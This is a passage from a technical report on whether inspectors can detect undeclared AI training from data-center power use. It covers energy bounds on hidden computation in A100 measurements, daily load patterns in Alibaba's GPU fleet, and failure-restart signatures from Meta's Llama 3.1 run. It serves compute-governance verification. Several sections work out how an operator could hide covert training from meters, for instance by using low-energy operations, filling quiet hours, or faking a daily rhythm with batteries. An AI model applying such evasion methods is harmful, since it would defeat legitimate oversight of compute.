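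A chip may also execute more operations than a training run needs. Training software often recomputes intermediate results because that can be faster than storing and fetching them. Both the original calculation and the repeat use energy, but a count based on the model's design includes only one of them. Under the 2025 proposal, the inspector would cap the ratio of executed operations to needed ones. A strict cap would make honest training less efficient, while a loose one would make it possible to hide other work.

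### The limit on hidden work

The A100 work examines how much computing an operator could hide by choosing operations that use little energy, which Baker and colleagues did not calculate. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector has a perfect meter and that the operator controls everything the chip runs.

The operator's freedom comes from the physics of the chip. Most of the energy in an arithmetic operation goes into switching circuits between 0 and 1. The energy per operation is

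r = α · (c / n) · V²

where α is the share of the circuitry that switches in each clock cycle, c is the total electrical capacitance of the circuitry, n is the number of operations completed per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. The numbers being multiplied affect α, since multiplying zeros flips few bits. The number format and the use of memory affect c/n. The voltage rises with the clock speed. A meter outside the chip measures none of these separately.

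Over an observation period, the energy use divides into three parts:

E = q_dec · C_dec + q_cov · C_cov + E₀

C_dec is the number of declared operations and C_cov the number of hidden, or covert, ones. q_dec and q_cov are the average energy used per operation of each kind. E₀ is the overhead, the energy the chip uses for anything other than operations, such as its idle power.

The inspector knows the total energy E from the meter and the number of operations C_dec from the declaration, but knows only a range for the energy per operation and for the overhead. Each declared operation uses between r_lo and r_hi, and the overhead lies within a range of width ΔE₀. An honest operator could use as much as r_hi · C_dec plus the highest overhead, so the inspector can raise an alarm only when E exceeds that amount.

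An operator who wants to hide as much as possible does the declared work at r_lo, keeps the overhead at its minimum, and uses hidden operations that cost the least the chip allows, r_cov. Hidden work can then use all the energy between the true total and the alarm level:

C_cov ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) · C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_cov

Let C_max be the number of operations the chip could do in the period at peak speed in the declared number format, and let h = C_dec / C_max be the declared utilization. Dividing both sides by C_max gives the energy limit on hidden work as a fraction of the chip's capacity.

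Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared operations take up at least a fraction h of the period, leaving at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, it can add at most (1 − h) · γ. The smaller of the two limits applies:

β(h) = min[ h · (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔE₀ / (r_cov · C_max), (1 − h) · γ ]

This β, the ambiguity bound, is an upper limit on the hidden computing that the energy reading cannot rule out. It is unrelated to the β in EasyRider's control rule. The bound can exceed 1 because C_max counts operations in the declared format, and hidden work may use a faster one.

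As h rises, the energy limit rises, because more declared work gives more cover, and the time limit falls. The worst case, β*, is where the two meet. With s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov and b = ΔE₀ / (r_cov · C_max), that point is

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ), β* = γ · (s + b) / (s + γ)

The bound holds only if the declared work actually ran. If it didn't, hidden work could also use the energy and time attributed to the declared work. Ruling that out requires a separate check, such as re-running parts of the declared work.

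### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues ran three experiments to find the values in the formula.

The first measured the range of energy per declared operation. The chip repeated a matrix multiplication with a known number of operations for about 1.5 seconds at a time, in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and input values. The inputs ranged from all zeros to a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns, which makes every bit of an input flip at each step. The combinations used between 0.786 and 19.5 pJ per operation. Number format changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, input values by 1.88, and memory use by only 1.04, though memory would matter more in programs that reuse their data less. For the bound, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector has confirmed the declared work ran in a 16-bit format, which narrows the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

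The second experiment measured overhead in five idle states. A cold chip with no program loaded drew as little as 62.9 watts, and a chip that had just finished heavy computing drew up to 96.2. Allowing for 5 percent meter error in each direction widens the range to 41.2 watts.

The third measured the extra energy used by each hidden operation. In each ten-second test, the chip did a fixed amount of declared work, then a varying amount of hidden work, then sat idle for the rest. The hidden work multiplied zeros, the input that takes the least energy. Total energy rose in a straight line with the number of hidden operations. The slope, which is the extra energy per operation, was 0.53 pJ for 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit numbers. Dividing the hidden work's total energy by its number of operations would have given a figure 0.26 to 0.39 pJ higher, because it would have included idle power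 that the chip draws anyway. The bound uses the lower confidence limit of the 8-bit result, 0.51 pJ.

The remaining values come from Nvidia's published peak speeds for the A100, which are 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice as many with 8-bit integers, so γ = 2. Then:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 0.42

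β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

A chip at 42 percent declared utilization does 131 trillion declared operations a second, which might use 144 watts or 287, depending mostly on the input values. That 143-watt difference plus the 41 watts of uncertain overhead leaves 184 watts for hidden work, enough for 361 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 0.51 pJ each. This rate is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, but the operations just fit in the free 58 percent of the time because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

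The bound deliberately combines the declared work, overhead and hidden work values most favorable to the operator, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also uses published peak speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached in their own programs, β* falls to 0.91. To find out how much of the gap an operator could use in practice, they built runs with hidden work that used as much energy as honest ones. The most successful run did declared work at 21.6 percent utilization and hid a further 41 percent of the machine's 16-bit capacity, almost twice the declared amount. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

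Even at the lower figure, an operator could hide 41 percent of a machine's capacity without making the energy reading look suspicious, so a meter alone would do little to deter them.

### What more knowledge would add

Extra information shrinks the bound by narrowing the ranges in the formula. Kimpson and colleagues add restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place:

| Added knowledge or assumption | Value that changes | β* |
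|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran in the declared 16-bit format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| Inspector re-runs the declared work at the same clock speed | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured examples | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Chip stays loaded with a program and data throughout | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

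The first big drop in the bound comes when the inspector re-runs the declared work on its own hardware, with the same inputs, to measure how much energy it uses. The operator can then no longer overstate that energy. Some uncertainty remains because the two sets of hardware differ. Measurements on four A100s agreed within 2 to 3 percent, and Kimpson and colleagues assume an uncertainty of 0.05 pJ. If the uncertainty is 0.2 pJ, a value they use for hardware from different vendors, the bound is about 0.54.

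Re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. Clock speed and voltage change together, and the energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this alone could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1, hardly better than before the re-run. They describe three ways to learn the clock speed: the chip could report it in a form that the inspector can authenticate, the site could lock all its clocks to a fixed speed, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions. None is ready to use, so the 0.34 figure and everything below it in the table describe what an inspector might achieve in the future.

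The drop to 0.071 depends on which hidden work matters. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model, one layer of Pythia-6.9B converted mostly to 8-bit integers and processing real text. It used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation in two configurations. At the lower confidence limit of 2.53 pJ, the operator can perform only a fifth as many operations with each spare joule as before.

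That floor may be too high for a well-optimized training run. In the first experiment, plain 16-bit matrix multiplication on the same type of chip never used more than 2.19 pJ per operation, even with the most energy-intensive inputs and with idle power included. Training consists largely of such multiplications, so an operator with efficient software might use less than 2.53 pJ per operation. Replacing 2.53 with 2.19 in the formula raises the bound only modestly, from 0.071 to about 0.08.

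The useful-work assumption also helps without the re-run. If the inspector knows only the number format but can assume that each hidden operation uses at least 2.53 pJ, the formula gives a worst case of 0.40, close to the 0.34 that re-running the work would give. This method does not require reading the clock, although an operator who varied the clock widely could raise the figure.

The last step rules out the overhead of a cold chip with nothing loaded, because a chip that is busy with declared and hidden work for the whole period cannot have overhead that low. This narrows the overhead range and lowers the bound to 0.059. Most of the remaining bound still comes from uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted on-site reading of the overhead would halve the bound to 0.030.

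An inspector might make a different assumption, that the hidden work uses 16-bit arithmetic, because Kimpson and colleagues argue that nobody would pre-train a leading model in 8-bit integers. Each hidden operation would then use at least 0.76 pJ and run no faster than a declared one. The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66 with the meter and format check alone, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with the re-run.

### From one A100 to a data center

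The A100 dates from 2020, and the assumption about formats is also out of date. On Nvidia's newer GB300, 8-bit integers would be a poor choice for hidden work, since Nvidia lists only 24 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations a second for a 72-GPU rack, against 360 quadrillion in 16-bit formats. But SemiAnalysis lists 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for each chip and 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit ones, so γ is 6 for 4-bit hidden work. If every other A100 value stayed the same, β* would rise from 1.16 to about 1.8. The other values would certainly change, and nobody has published them for a newer chip. Still, being able to train in 4-bit formats probably makes the inspector's position worse.

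Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter on the chip, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure. An inspector would use a separate meter on the power cable. That meter would also measure conversion losses and perhaps cooling, which would widen the overhead range. The computing service they used did not let them set the clock speed, so the declared range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ covers only a narrow band of speeds. An operator who can change the clock speed could widen the declared range.

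They also measured single chips and offer no version of the bound for a whole facility. In a facility, thousands of chips share power and cooling equipment, and the operator can choose how to divide declared work among chips and number formats. The fractions in the table may therefore not carry over, but they give a sense of scale. Nvidia's 100-megawatt Rubin site could do 1.2 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations in 90 days. Even if an inspector somehow achieved the best A100 figure, 0.059, at such a site, hidden work could reach 7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time and pass 10²⁶ in about four months. At 0.41, it could reach 5 × 10²⁶ in 90 days.

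The usefulness of an energy reading depends heavily on how much work the operator has declared. The formula gives these bounds for the A100 when the inspector has checked only the number format:

| Declared utilization | Cheapest hidden operations (0.51 pJ) | Hidden operations as costly as the language-model layer (2.53 pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.27 |
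| 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Energy is strong evidence at a site that the operator declares idle or lightly used. An idle A100 draws at most 101 watts, including the allowance for meter error. Hidden training at a quarter of the chip's 16-bit capacity would add about 200 watts at 2.53 pJ per operation, and the operator would have no honest explanation for the increase. If the operator says the machines are switched off, they should not draw even idle power.

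At a busy site, the same reading is weak evidence. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly achieves about 50 percent of a chip's theoretical peak, which is close to the utilization at which the A100 bound is highest. A run with no hidden work could use much more or much less energy at that level depending on its data and software, and this variation is large enough to mask a large amount of hidden work. The bound may overstate the danger here, because it is calculated as if the other half of the chip's time were free. Much of that time consists of short waits for memory or other chips, and fitting a second training run into them would be difficult.

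At very high utilization the bound falls again, but only because the chip has no time left for more work. Baker and colleagues also proposed counting active chip-hours and asking whether the declared work, run efficiently, would have needed all of them. A declared job that took twice as many chip-hours as it should have would be suspicious even if its energy use looked normal. This check depends on a good estimate of the efficiency the operator could have achieved, and Baker and colleagues expect significant error in such estimates. At an inference site, the inspector could also compare the energy used with the amount of service the operator says it delivered.

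## High load without a daily rhythm: Alibaba's fleet of 155,410 GPUs

An inspector can learn little about a busy site from its total energy, so they may look instead at how the load changes over the day. A site that answers people's requests should draw less power at night, when they sleep, while a training run continues at all hours. By this argument, a large site whose load stays close to its peak day and night is probably training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers finding computing sites by searching utility records for high, continuous and flat loads.

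The argument depends on both the level of the load and its rhythm. The level is how much power the site draws compared with what its equipment could draw, and the rhythm is the rise and fall that repeats every day. A site that runs half its chips around the clock has a middling level and no rhythm, while an inference site may reach a high level every afternoon and fall back at night. An inspector can detect a rhythm with a meter alone, but judging the level also requires knowing the capacity of the equipment, for instance from a count of the chips. Load factor doesn't show the level, because a steady 30 megawatts gives a load factor of 1.0 whether the equipment could draw 30 megawatts or 100.

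### A flat load from a fleet that mostly does inference

The best public data for testing the argument come from *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which released a six-month record, or trace, of the jobs on 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Online inference, which answers requests as they arrive, makes up 54.6 percent of the workload. Offline inference, which processes large batches that nobody is waiting for, makes up 21.6 percent, training 19.5 percent and development work 3.4 percent. The trace leaves out the pre-training of the very largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters. If a flat load were a good sign of large training runs, this fleet's load should not be flat.

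*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), a separate study by Meiyi Li of Louisiana State University, estimated the fleet's hourly power over 185 days from the trace. The fleet averaged 55.8 megawatts, including cooling. Its daily swing, the gap between the highest and lowest hour within a day, averaged 3.42 megawatts, or 6.13 percent of average power. Some of that swing is irregular, and averaging each hour of the day over the whole period reduces it to 3.04 percent, with the low at 6 a.m. and the high at 5 p.m. This fleet, which does about four times as much inference as training, therefore has almost no daily rhythm.

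The load factor was 0.82, and growth in power draw explains most of the shortfall from 1.0. The fleet drew 46.3 megawatts in the first week and 64.3 in the last. A load that rose steadily between those values, with no variation within the day, would have a load factor of 0.86.

A site with an obvious rhythm can have a similar load factor. In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) used requests from a Microsoft Azure trace to simulate one day at a site with 240 servers that run only inference. The site's power follows the working day and peaks in the afternoon, yet its load factor for the day is 0.84. An inspector looking for a rhythm should therefore average the daily power profile over several weeks and give little weight to the load factor.

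The Alibaba figures combine 17 clusters, but an inspector would usually meter one site, and smaller loads fluctuate more relative to their average. Li found that the size of a cluster's fluctuations grew roughly as its average power raised to the 0.66, so a cluster with a tenth of the power would fluctuate about 2.2 times as much relative to its average, though anything from 1.03 to 2.8 times would fit. A single Alibaba cluster might well have a daily swing above 10 percent.

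### Estimating power without a meter

Li had no readings from a power meter. The trace records how many GPUs each job held in each hour and how busy they were, and Li converted this into energy with the formula

E = T · w · [φ + (1 − φ) · g(u)]

Here T is a GPU's rated power, and w is the number of GPU-hours that jobs held. φ is the share of rated power that an idle GPU draws, which Li set at 0.20. The utilization u is the share of time that the GPU's processors are busy. The curve g gives the rise in power above idle at each utilization and differs between training, online inference and offline inference. Li then added power for the ordinary processors in each server and for GPUs that no job held, and multiplied the total by a PUE of 1.2.

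Li recalculated the series 300 times with different assumptions, and the average mostly fell between 45.7 and 69.1 megawatts. This range mainly reflects uncertainty about the overall power level, because each recalculation applied its assumptions to all 185 days. Most recalculations therefore raised or lowered the whole series and changed its shape much less.

Two assumptions do affect the daily rhythm. Li used a fixed PUE, which removes any effect of the weather on cooling. Li also assumed that a GPU serving users draws 43 percent of its rated power when its reported utilization is close to zero, and 64 percent when it is fully busy. Even if demand fell from its maximum to almost nothing overnight, the modeled power of those GPUs would drop by only a third, so part of the flatness is built into the model. The 43 percent floor has some support, since the published measurements that Li collected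 for online inference run from 36 to 93 percent of rated power, but only a meter at Alibaba could confirm the 6.13 percent.

### Why power varies less than requests

Demand has a strong daily rhythm, including at Alibaba. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes the company's inference software, covers a week of traffic to a chat service, an internal coding agent and a customer service system. Requests rose during the day and fell late at night. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), requests to hosted models are lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and peak between 3 and 4 p.m., with a second plateau in the evening.

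*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analyzes the longest record, 6.12 billion requests to one inference platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, Universal Time, and lower overnight and at weekends. This pattern lasted all year, although total requests rose and later fell considerably.

Much of this rhythm doesn't show up in metered power, partly because of how language models generate text. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. It reads much the same weights whether it serves a few requests or many, so power falls proportionally less than demand. Wilkins and colleagues put a GPU's draw at 40 to 60 percent of its rated power while it generates tokens, compared with 80 to 90 percent while it processes a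 prompt.

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues measured the effect at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They ran the language model Llama-3 70B on a server with four H100 GPUs. The server's power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second, although it could handle 50 conversation requests or 100 coding requests a second within their limits on delay. Demand on such a server could therefore double from 25 requests a second with hardly any change in its power.

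Operators also keep more GPUs running at night than they need. Departments at Alibaba reserve enough GPUs to cover their daily peak, failures and special events. In Li's reconstruction, GPUs not assigned to any job account for only 1.58 percent of IT power. Many of the reserved GPUs do very little work but still draw at least their idle power. Li and colleagues report a median utilization of 6 percent for online inference. Ordinary processors and other server components account for another 31 percent of IT power, which further weakens the GPUs' daily rhythm in the total.

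Alibaba's departments can temporarily release GPUs they do not need, and this spare capacity can reach 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. Low-priority jobs, nearly all of them offline inference, run on these GPUs at a discount until the department wants them back. The scheduling system raised the share of GPUs allocated to jobs from 68 to 93 percent. Li's figures are consistent with low-priority jobs filling spare capacity. Within a cluster, the different types of work partly offset one another, so their total fluctuates 35 percent less than it would if they varied independently.

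Hidden training could fill the same gap. Flattening a swing of 15 megawatts either side of the average takes 360 megawatt-hours of filler a day. B200 chips using that much energy could complete 10²⁶ operations in 27 days at their measured 8-bit efficiency. The site's load would be flat, and the operator could truthfully say that other companies fill their quiet hours with batch jobs.

### When training and inference have the same load factor

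Vercellino and colleagues also used their measurements to simulate two whole data centers for a year, minute by minute. One is a 10-megawatt site that runs training and fine-tuning jobs, with submission times based on records from an AI laboratory in Shanghai. The other is a 1-megawatt site that serves chat and coding requests, with timing based on Azure's published traffic. They ran each simulation at four levels of utilization, meaning the average share of servers in use. The load factors below come from the peak-to-average power ratios they report.

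| Servers in use, on average | Load factor, training and fine-tuning | Load factor, inference | Inference requests not served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 15% |

At 40 percent utilization and above, the two sites have nearly the same load factor. Utilization affects load factor far more than whether a site runs training or inference. The inference site has a clear daily pattern at moderate utilization, with power rising after 9 a.m. and falling after 10 p.m. The pattern fades at 80 percent because the servers are already full for much of the day, so extra requests can't raise the load.

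Job submissions at the training site also follow a daily rhythm, rising after 8 a.m. and peaking after 4 p.m. At 80 percent utilization, jobs wait in a queue for 6.5 hours on average, and the queue keeps the servers busy through the night.

These results do not carry over to a single large training run. The simulated site handled between 2,500 and 10,000 jobs a day, whereas one run that occupied a whole site for weeks would keep the load flat throughout the day. The simulation is still evidence against the idea that a daily rhythm rules out training, because a site that runs many small experiments can have a rhythm much like that of a chat service.

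The inference site in the simulation also varies more than Alibaba's fleet, probably because the two use their servers differently. The simulation spreads requests over only as many servers as it needs and leaves the rest idle. Each idle server draws 420 watts, about an eighth of its rated power. Alibaba's services keep their GPUs, and other jobs use some of the idle capacity. An inspector who knew only that two sites did inference could not predict which would have the stronger daily rhythm.

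Electricity planners already treat the kind of work and the daily pattern as separate choices. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a tool for generating data center load profiles that lets users choose training, inference or mixed work, and choose a daily pattern separately. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, used it to create two profiles for the same 100-megawatt mixed-use site. The load factor was 0.95 with the nearly flat pattern and 0.85 with the business-hours pattern. Both are planning assumptions, not measurements.

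### Other sources of a flat load

An inference site's load could be flat because the site has too few chips. In the 80 percent case above, the site turns away about one request in seven, and Vercellino and colleagues expect operators to avoid this by running inference sites less full. But *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that providers may instead shorten the input or send requests to a compressed version of the model when demand is high. Users would then get somewhat worse answers in the afternoon, and the servers could stay near their limit for longer without turning people away.

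Traffic from several time zones also evens out demand over the day. If a site served three equally large regions eight hours apart, and demand in each followed a smooth daily wave, the three waves would cancel. With two such regions, the relative swing would be half that of a single region. Real traffic is less evenly spread, and even the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, with about 315,000 users, had a clear daily peak.

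So far there is little sign that software agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, have removed the daily rhythm, although they could work through the night. Requests to Alibaba's internal coding agent fell late at night like the others, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* suggests that batch jobs and automated workflows contribute substantially to the weekday peaks. People may still start most automated work during office hours. If agents take on longer tasks, more of their work will run into the night.

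An inspector who searches utility records for undeclared sites has many more flat loads to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, telephone exchanges and buildings with heavy refrigeration. Cryptocurrency mines are perhaps the closest match, since they are also full of computers running at full power around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts and individual sites of up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load cannot by itself identify an AI site. An inspector who already knows that a building is full of GPUs can rule out these other industries, but not batch inference or full servers.

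### How weather gives a training site a rhythm

None of the three power models includes the afternoon rise in cooling power. Li's model and the one by Wilkins and colleagues use a fixed PUE, and the one by Vercellino and colleagues leaves cooling out.

The omission could be as large as the swing an inspector is looking for. The computing equipment in Alibaba's fleet draws 43.6 megawatts under Li's central assumptions. Suppose the equipment at a training site drew that much constantly, and the site's PUE rose from an illustrative 1.15 at night to 1.25 in the afternoon. The site's total load would vary by 4.4 megawatts, or about 8 percent, which is more than Li's 6.13 percent for a fleet that mostly does inference.

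Comparing weekdays with weekends can help an inspector tell whether an afternoon rise in power comes from user demand or cooling. User demand drops on Saturday and Sunday, but the afternoons are just as warm. If the rise is equally large all week and follows the outdoor temperature, it probably comes from cooling. A smaller rise at the weekend suggests user demand. Metering the IT equipment separately from the cooling would distinguish the two more directly, if the operator allows it.

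Weather can also affect the computing itself, and Meta saw small daily changes in speed during its Llama 3.1 training run. A training site might develop a larger daily rhythm by selling flexibility to the grid. Butt and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a cluster of 256 GPUs cut its power by 25 percent for three hours. If a site did this every afternoon, its power would dip at about the time an inference site's power usually peaks.

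### The level of the load

If the rhythm is unreliable, the level might still help, because training works the chips hard. Li collected published measurements of GPU power for different kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Average GPU power, as a share of rated power |
|---|---|
| Training (H100) | 69–87% |
| Offline inference | 64–91% |
| Online inference | 36–93% |

The ranges overlap so much that an average of 80 percent could come from any of the three. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulation, the inference site reached 80 percent of its rated power and the training site reached 73 percent. Their training jobs were small benchmarks with many pauses, so a well-run large job would probably reach a higher share, but the comparison shows how much that share depends on the particular software.

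A low average power draw, such as 50 percent of rated power, suggests that a site is not running an efficient training job, but reinforcement learning weakens that inference. In this form of training, the model writes many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. While the model writes, its GPUs do the same work as at an inference site and may draw the same 40 to 60 percent of rated power.

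Suppose GPUs spend 70 percent of their time generating answers at half their rated power and 30 percent updating the weights at 85 percent. They would average 60.5 percent of rated power, just below the 64 percent that Li assigns to a fully busy online-inference GPU. GPUs generating answers in very large batches might draw considerably more, as they do in offline inference. Power level alone therefore can't distinguish this kind of training from inference.

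Reinforcement learning may also weaken the one-second swing. Scher and Thiergart point out that separate batches of inference do not need close links between them, so GPUs that are only generating answers do not have to synchronize. Their work does not depend on user demand, though, so the load can stay flat through the night at a level typical of a chat service.

### How much a flat load should change an inspector's mind

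A flat load is evidence of training only to the extent that it is more common at training sites than at permitted ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(flat | training) / P(flat | permitted work)

The inspector multiplies the odds of forbidden training before the observation by this likelihood ratio to get the odds afterward. Nobody has published months of metered power from a representative set of known sites, so any figures are guesses. If, for illustration, 90 percent of sites with forbidden training and 60 percent of permitted sites have flat power draw, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

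Suppose also that 100 out of 1,000 sites run forbidden training. The inspector would see:

| | Flat load | Clear daily rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training (100 sites) | 90 | 10 |
| Permitted work (900 sites) | 540 | 360 |

Of the 630 sites with a flat load, 90 (14 percent) are training. Before looking at the load, the inspector would have put the chance that a site was training at 10 percent. That increase is too small to justify an accusation, and investigating every flat site would mean 540 visits to sites that aren't training.

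The first few weeks of observation are enough to establish that a site's load is flat, and further flat days add almost no evidence. A site that is flat on Monday because it runs batch jobs at night will be flat on Tuesday for the same reason, so the days are not independent. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each flat day, which gives a factor of 58 after ten days, would therefore overstate the evidence.

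On these figures, a clear daily rhythm is more informative than the lack of one. It appears at 10 percent of training sites and 40 percent of permitted ones, so seeing it divides the odds that a site is training by four. Of the 370 sites with a rhythm, only 10 (2.7 percent) are training.

Even so, a daily rhythm is evidence mainly against training that would take up most of a site. Suppose a site averages 100 megawatts, with 80 going to inference that has a daily swing of 30 percent and 20 going to a constant hidden training run. The whole site then has a daily swing of 24 percent, which an inspector would have no reason to find odd. Over 90 days the hidden run would use 43 gigawatt-hours, more than four times the energy that 10²⁶ operations need at the B200's measured 8-bit efficiency.

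An operator could also create a daily rhythm on purpose by slowing the GPUs every night, though the training run would then take longer. A battery could create the rhythm without slowing the GPUs. It would need 115 megawatt-hours of storage to add a swing of 15 megawatts either side of the average, the same as to remove one.

The likelihood ratio improves if the inspector compares a site only with others that have declared similar work. Most permitted sites that serve chat users in a single country should have a daily rhythm. If, for illustration, only 15 percent of them looked flat, the ratio would be 6, and an initial probability of 10 percent would rise to 40 percent. A site's own history may be even more useful. The rhythm in Nixon and colleagues' data survived a year of large changes in total traffic, so if a chat service suddenly lost its rhythm, the operator would need to explain why.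 The operator might say that it had added batch jobs or run out of spare servers, and the inspector could check either answer against the site's request records.

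## Checkpoints, failures and restarts: the Llama 3.1 405B run

A flat load is weak evidence of training, but interruptions in that load may be stronger evidence. When one chip fails in a large synchronous run, every other chip has to stop too, so thousands of GPUs can fall idle together for several minutes. There is no obvious reason for this to happen many times a week at a site that only answers requests. These stops are also harder to smooth than the one-second swing.

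### Meta's run in 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the best-documented large training run, which produced Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. The run used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, eight to a server, and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reports 400 trillion operations a second for each GPU at that scale, so 16,384 GPUs would take 67 days to finish the run without a break.

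Meta counted 466 interruptions during one 54-day period of the run, or one every 2.8 hours on average. It had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware or change settings. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78 percent of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant manual intervention.

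Meta spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. If that figure holds for the 54 days, the interruptions took up at most 130 hours, or an average of 17 minutes each. The GPUs ran at full power for part of that time, because after a failure a run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the lost work.

Meta has since published the same kind of count for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

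| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3.1 405B | Later 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| PCIe device | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Everything else | 78 (19%) | 225 (33%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. Meta's 2024 report gives 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs, which does not match its count of 148 out of 419.

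Meta also reports that power use across the data center could change by tens of megawatts at once when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or for communication, or when the whole job started or shut down. It published no power recordings, and the figure seems high for this run alone. Vercellino and colleagues cite a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for an H100 server of this type. At that peak, the run's 2,048 servers would draw about 17 megawatts in total, so their power use could not change by more than that. Meta refers to "tens of thousands of GPUs", so it may have had larger clusters in mind.

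The run's speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because midday heat affected the GPUs' voltage and clock speed. If power varied by the same proportion, the change would be about 0.3 megawatts at most, too small to distinguish from the afternoon rise in cooling power.

### From start to finish

A run begins with its GPUs close to idle. Vercellino and colleagues recorded several starts on servers with four H100s each, measuring only the power drawn by the GPUs and CPUs. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, power took about three minutes to ramp up while the servers loaded the model and data and divided the training state among the GPUs. The ramp took about as long on sixteen servers as on two.

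The load can also change in the middle of a run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs in one stage and 16,384 in others. Doubling the number of GPUs would have added 8 or 9 megawatts, and the load would have stayed at the new level for weeks.

The software occasionally pauses training to evaluate the model, and the effect on power depends on the kind of model. Vercellino and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator, which has to produce images before they can be scored. On sixteen servers, power moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts as quiet periods alternated with short bursts of heavy computing. The same servers would draw about 6.7 kilowatts when idle and 56 at their rated maximum. Evaluating a language model can take much less computing. An operator could also evaluate a saved copy on other machines without pausing the run, so the absence of evaluation pauses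 is not evidence against training.

A chip failure sets off a longer sequence. Salpekar and colleagues timed most of the steps of a full restart on 98,000 H100s:

| Step | Duration | Probable power |
|---|---|---|
| The other GPUs wait until the software notices the failure | Depends on the time limit, such as 60 seconds | Somewhat above idle |
| The scheduler finds a replacement machine | Up to 5 minutes, or much less with spares on standby | Near idle |
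| The servers restart the software and load the checkpoint | Similar at all cluster sizes | Near idle |
| The GPUs rebuild their connections | About 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs | Near idle |
| The run completes its first iteration | Several minutes, compared with a normal 20 seconds | Uneven, rising |
| The run repeats the lost work | On average, half the time between checkpoints | Full |

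Salpekar and colleagues give no power readings, so the last column is inferred from what the GPUs are doing at each step. Waiting GPUs probably draw more than idle ones because a few of their processing units keep checking whether data has arrived. With spare machines on standby, the whole restart took up to 10 minutes, not counting the repeated work.

When the run ends, power falls within seconds and stays low until the operator gives the machines another job. If the next job is ready, the gap may last only as long as a restart.

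### Why the checkpoint itself is a weak sign

In the simplest method of saving, every GPU stops until the checkpoint is safely in storage. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the resulting drop as

d = (1 − κ) · P

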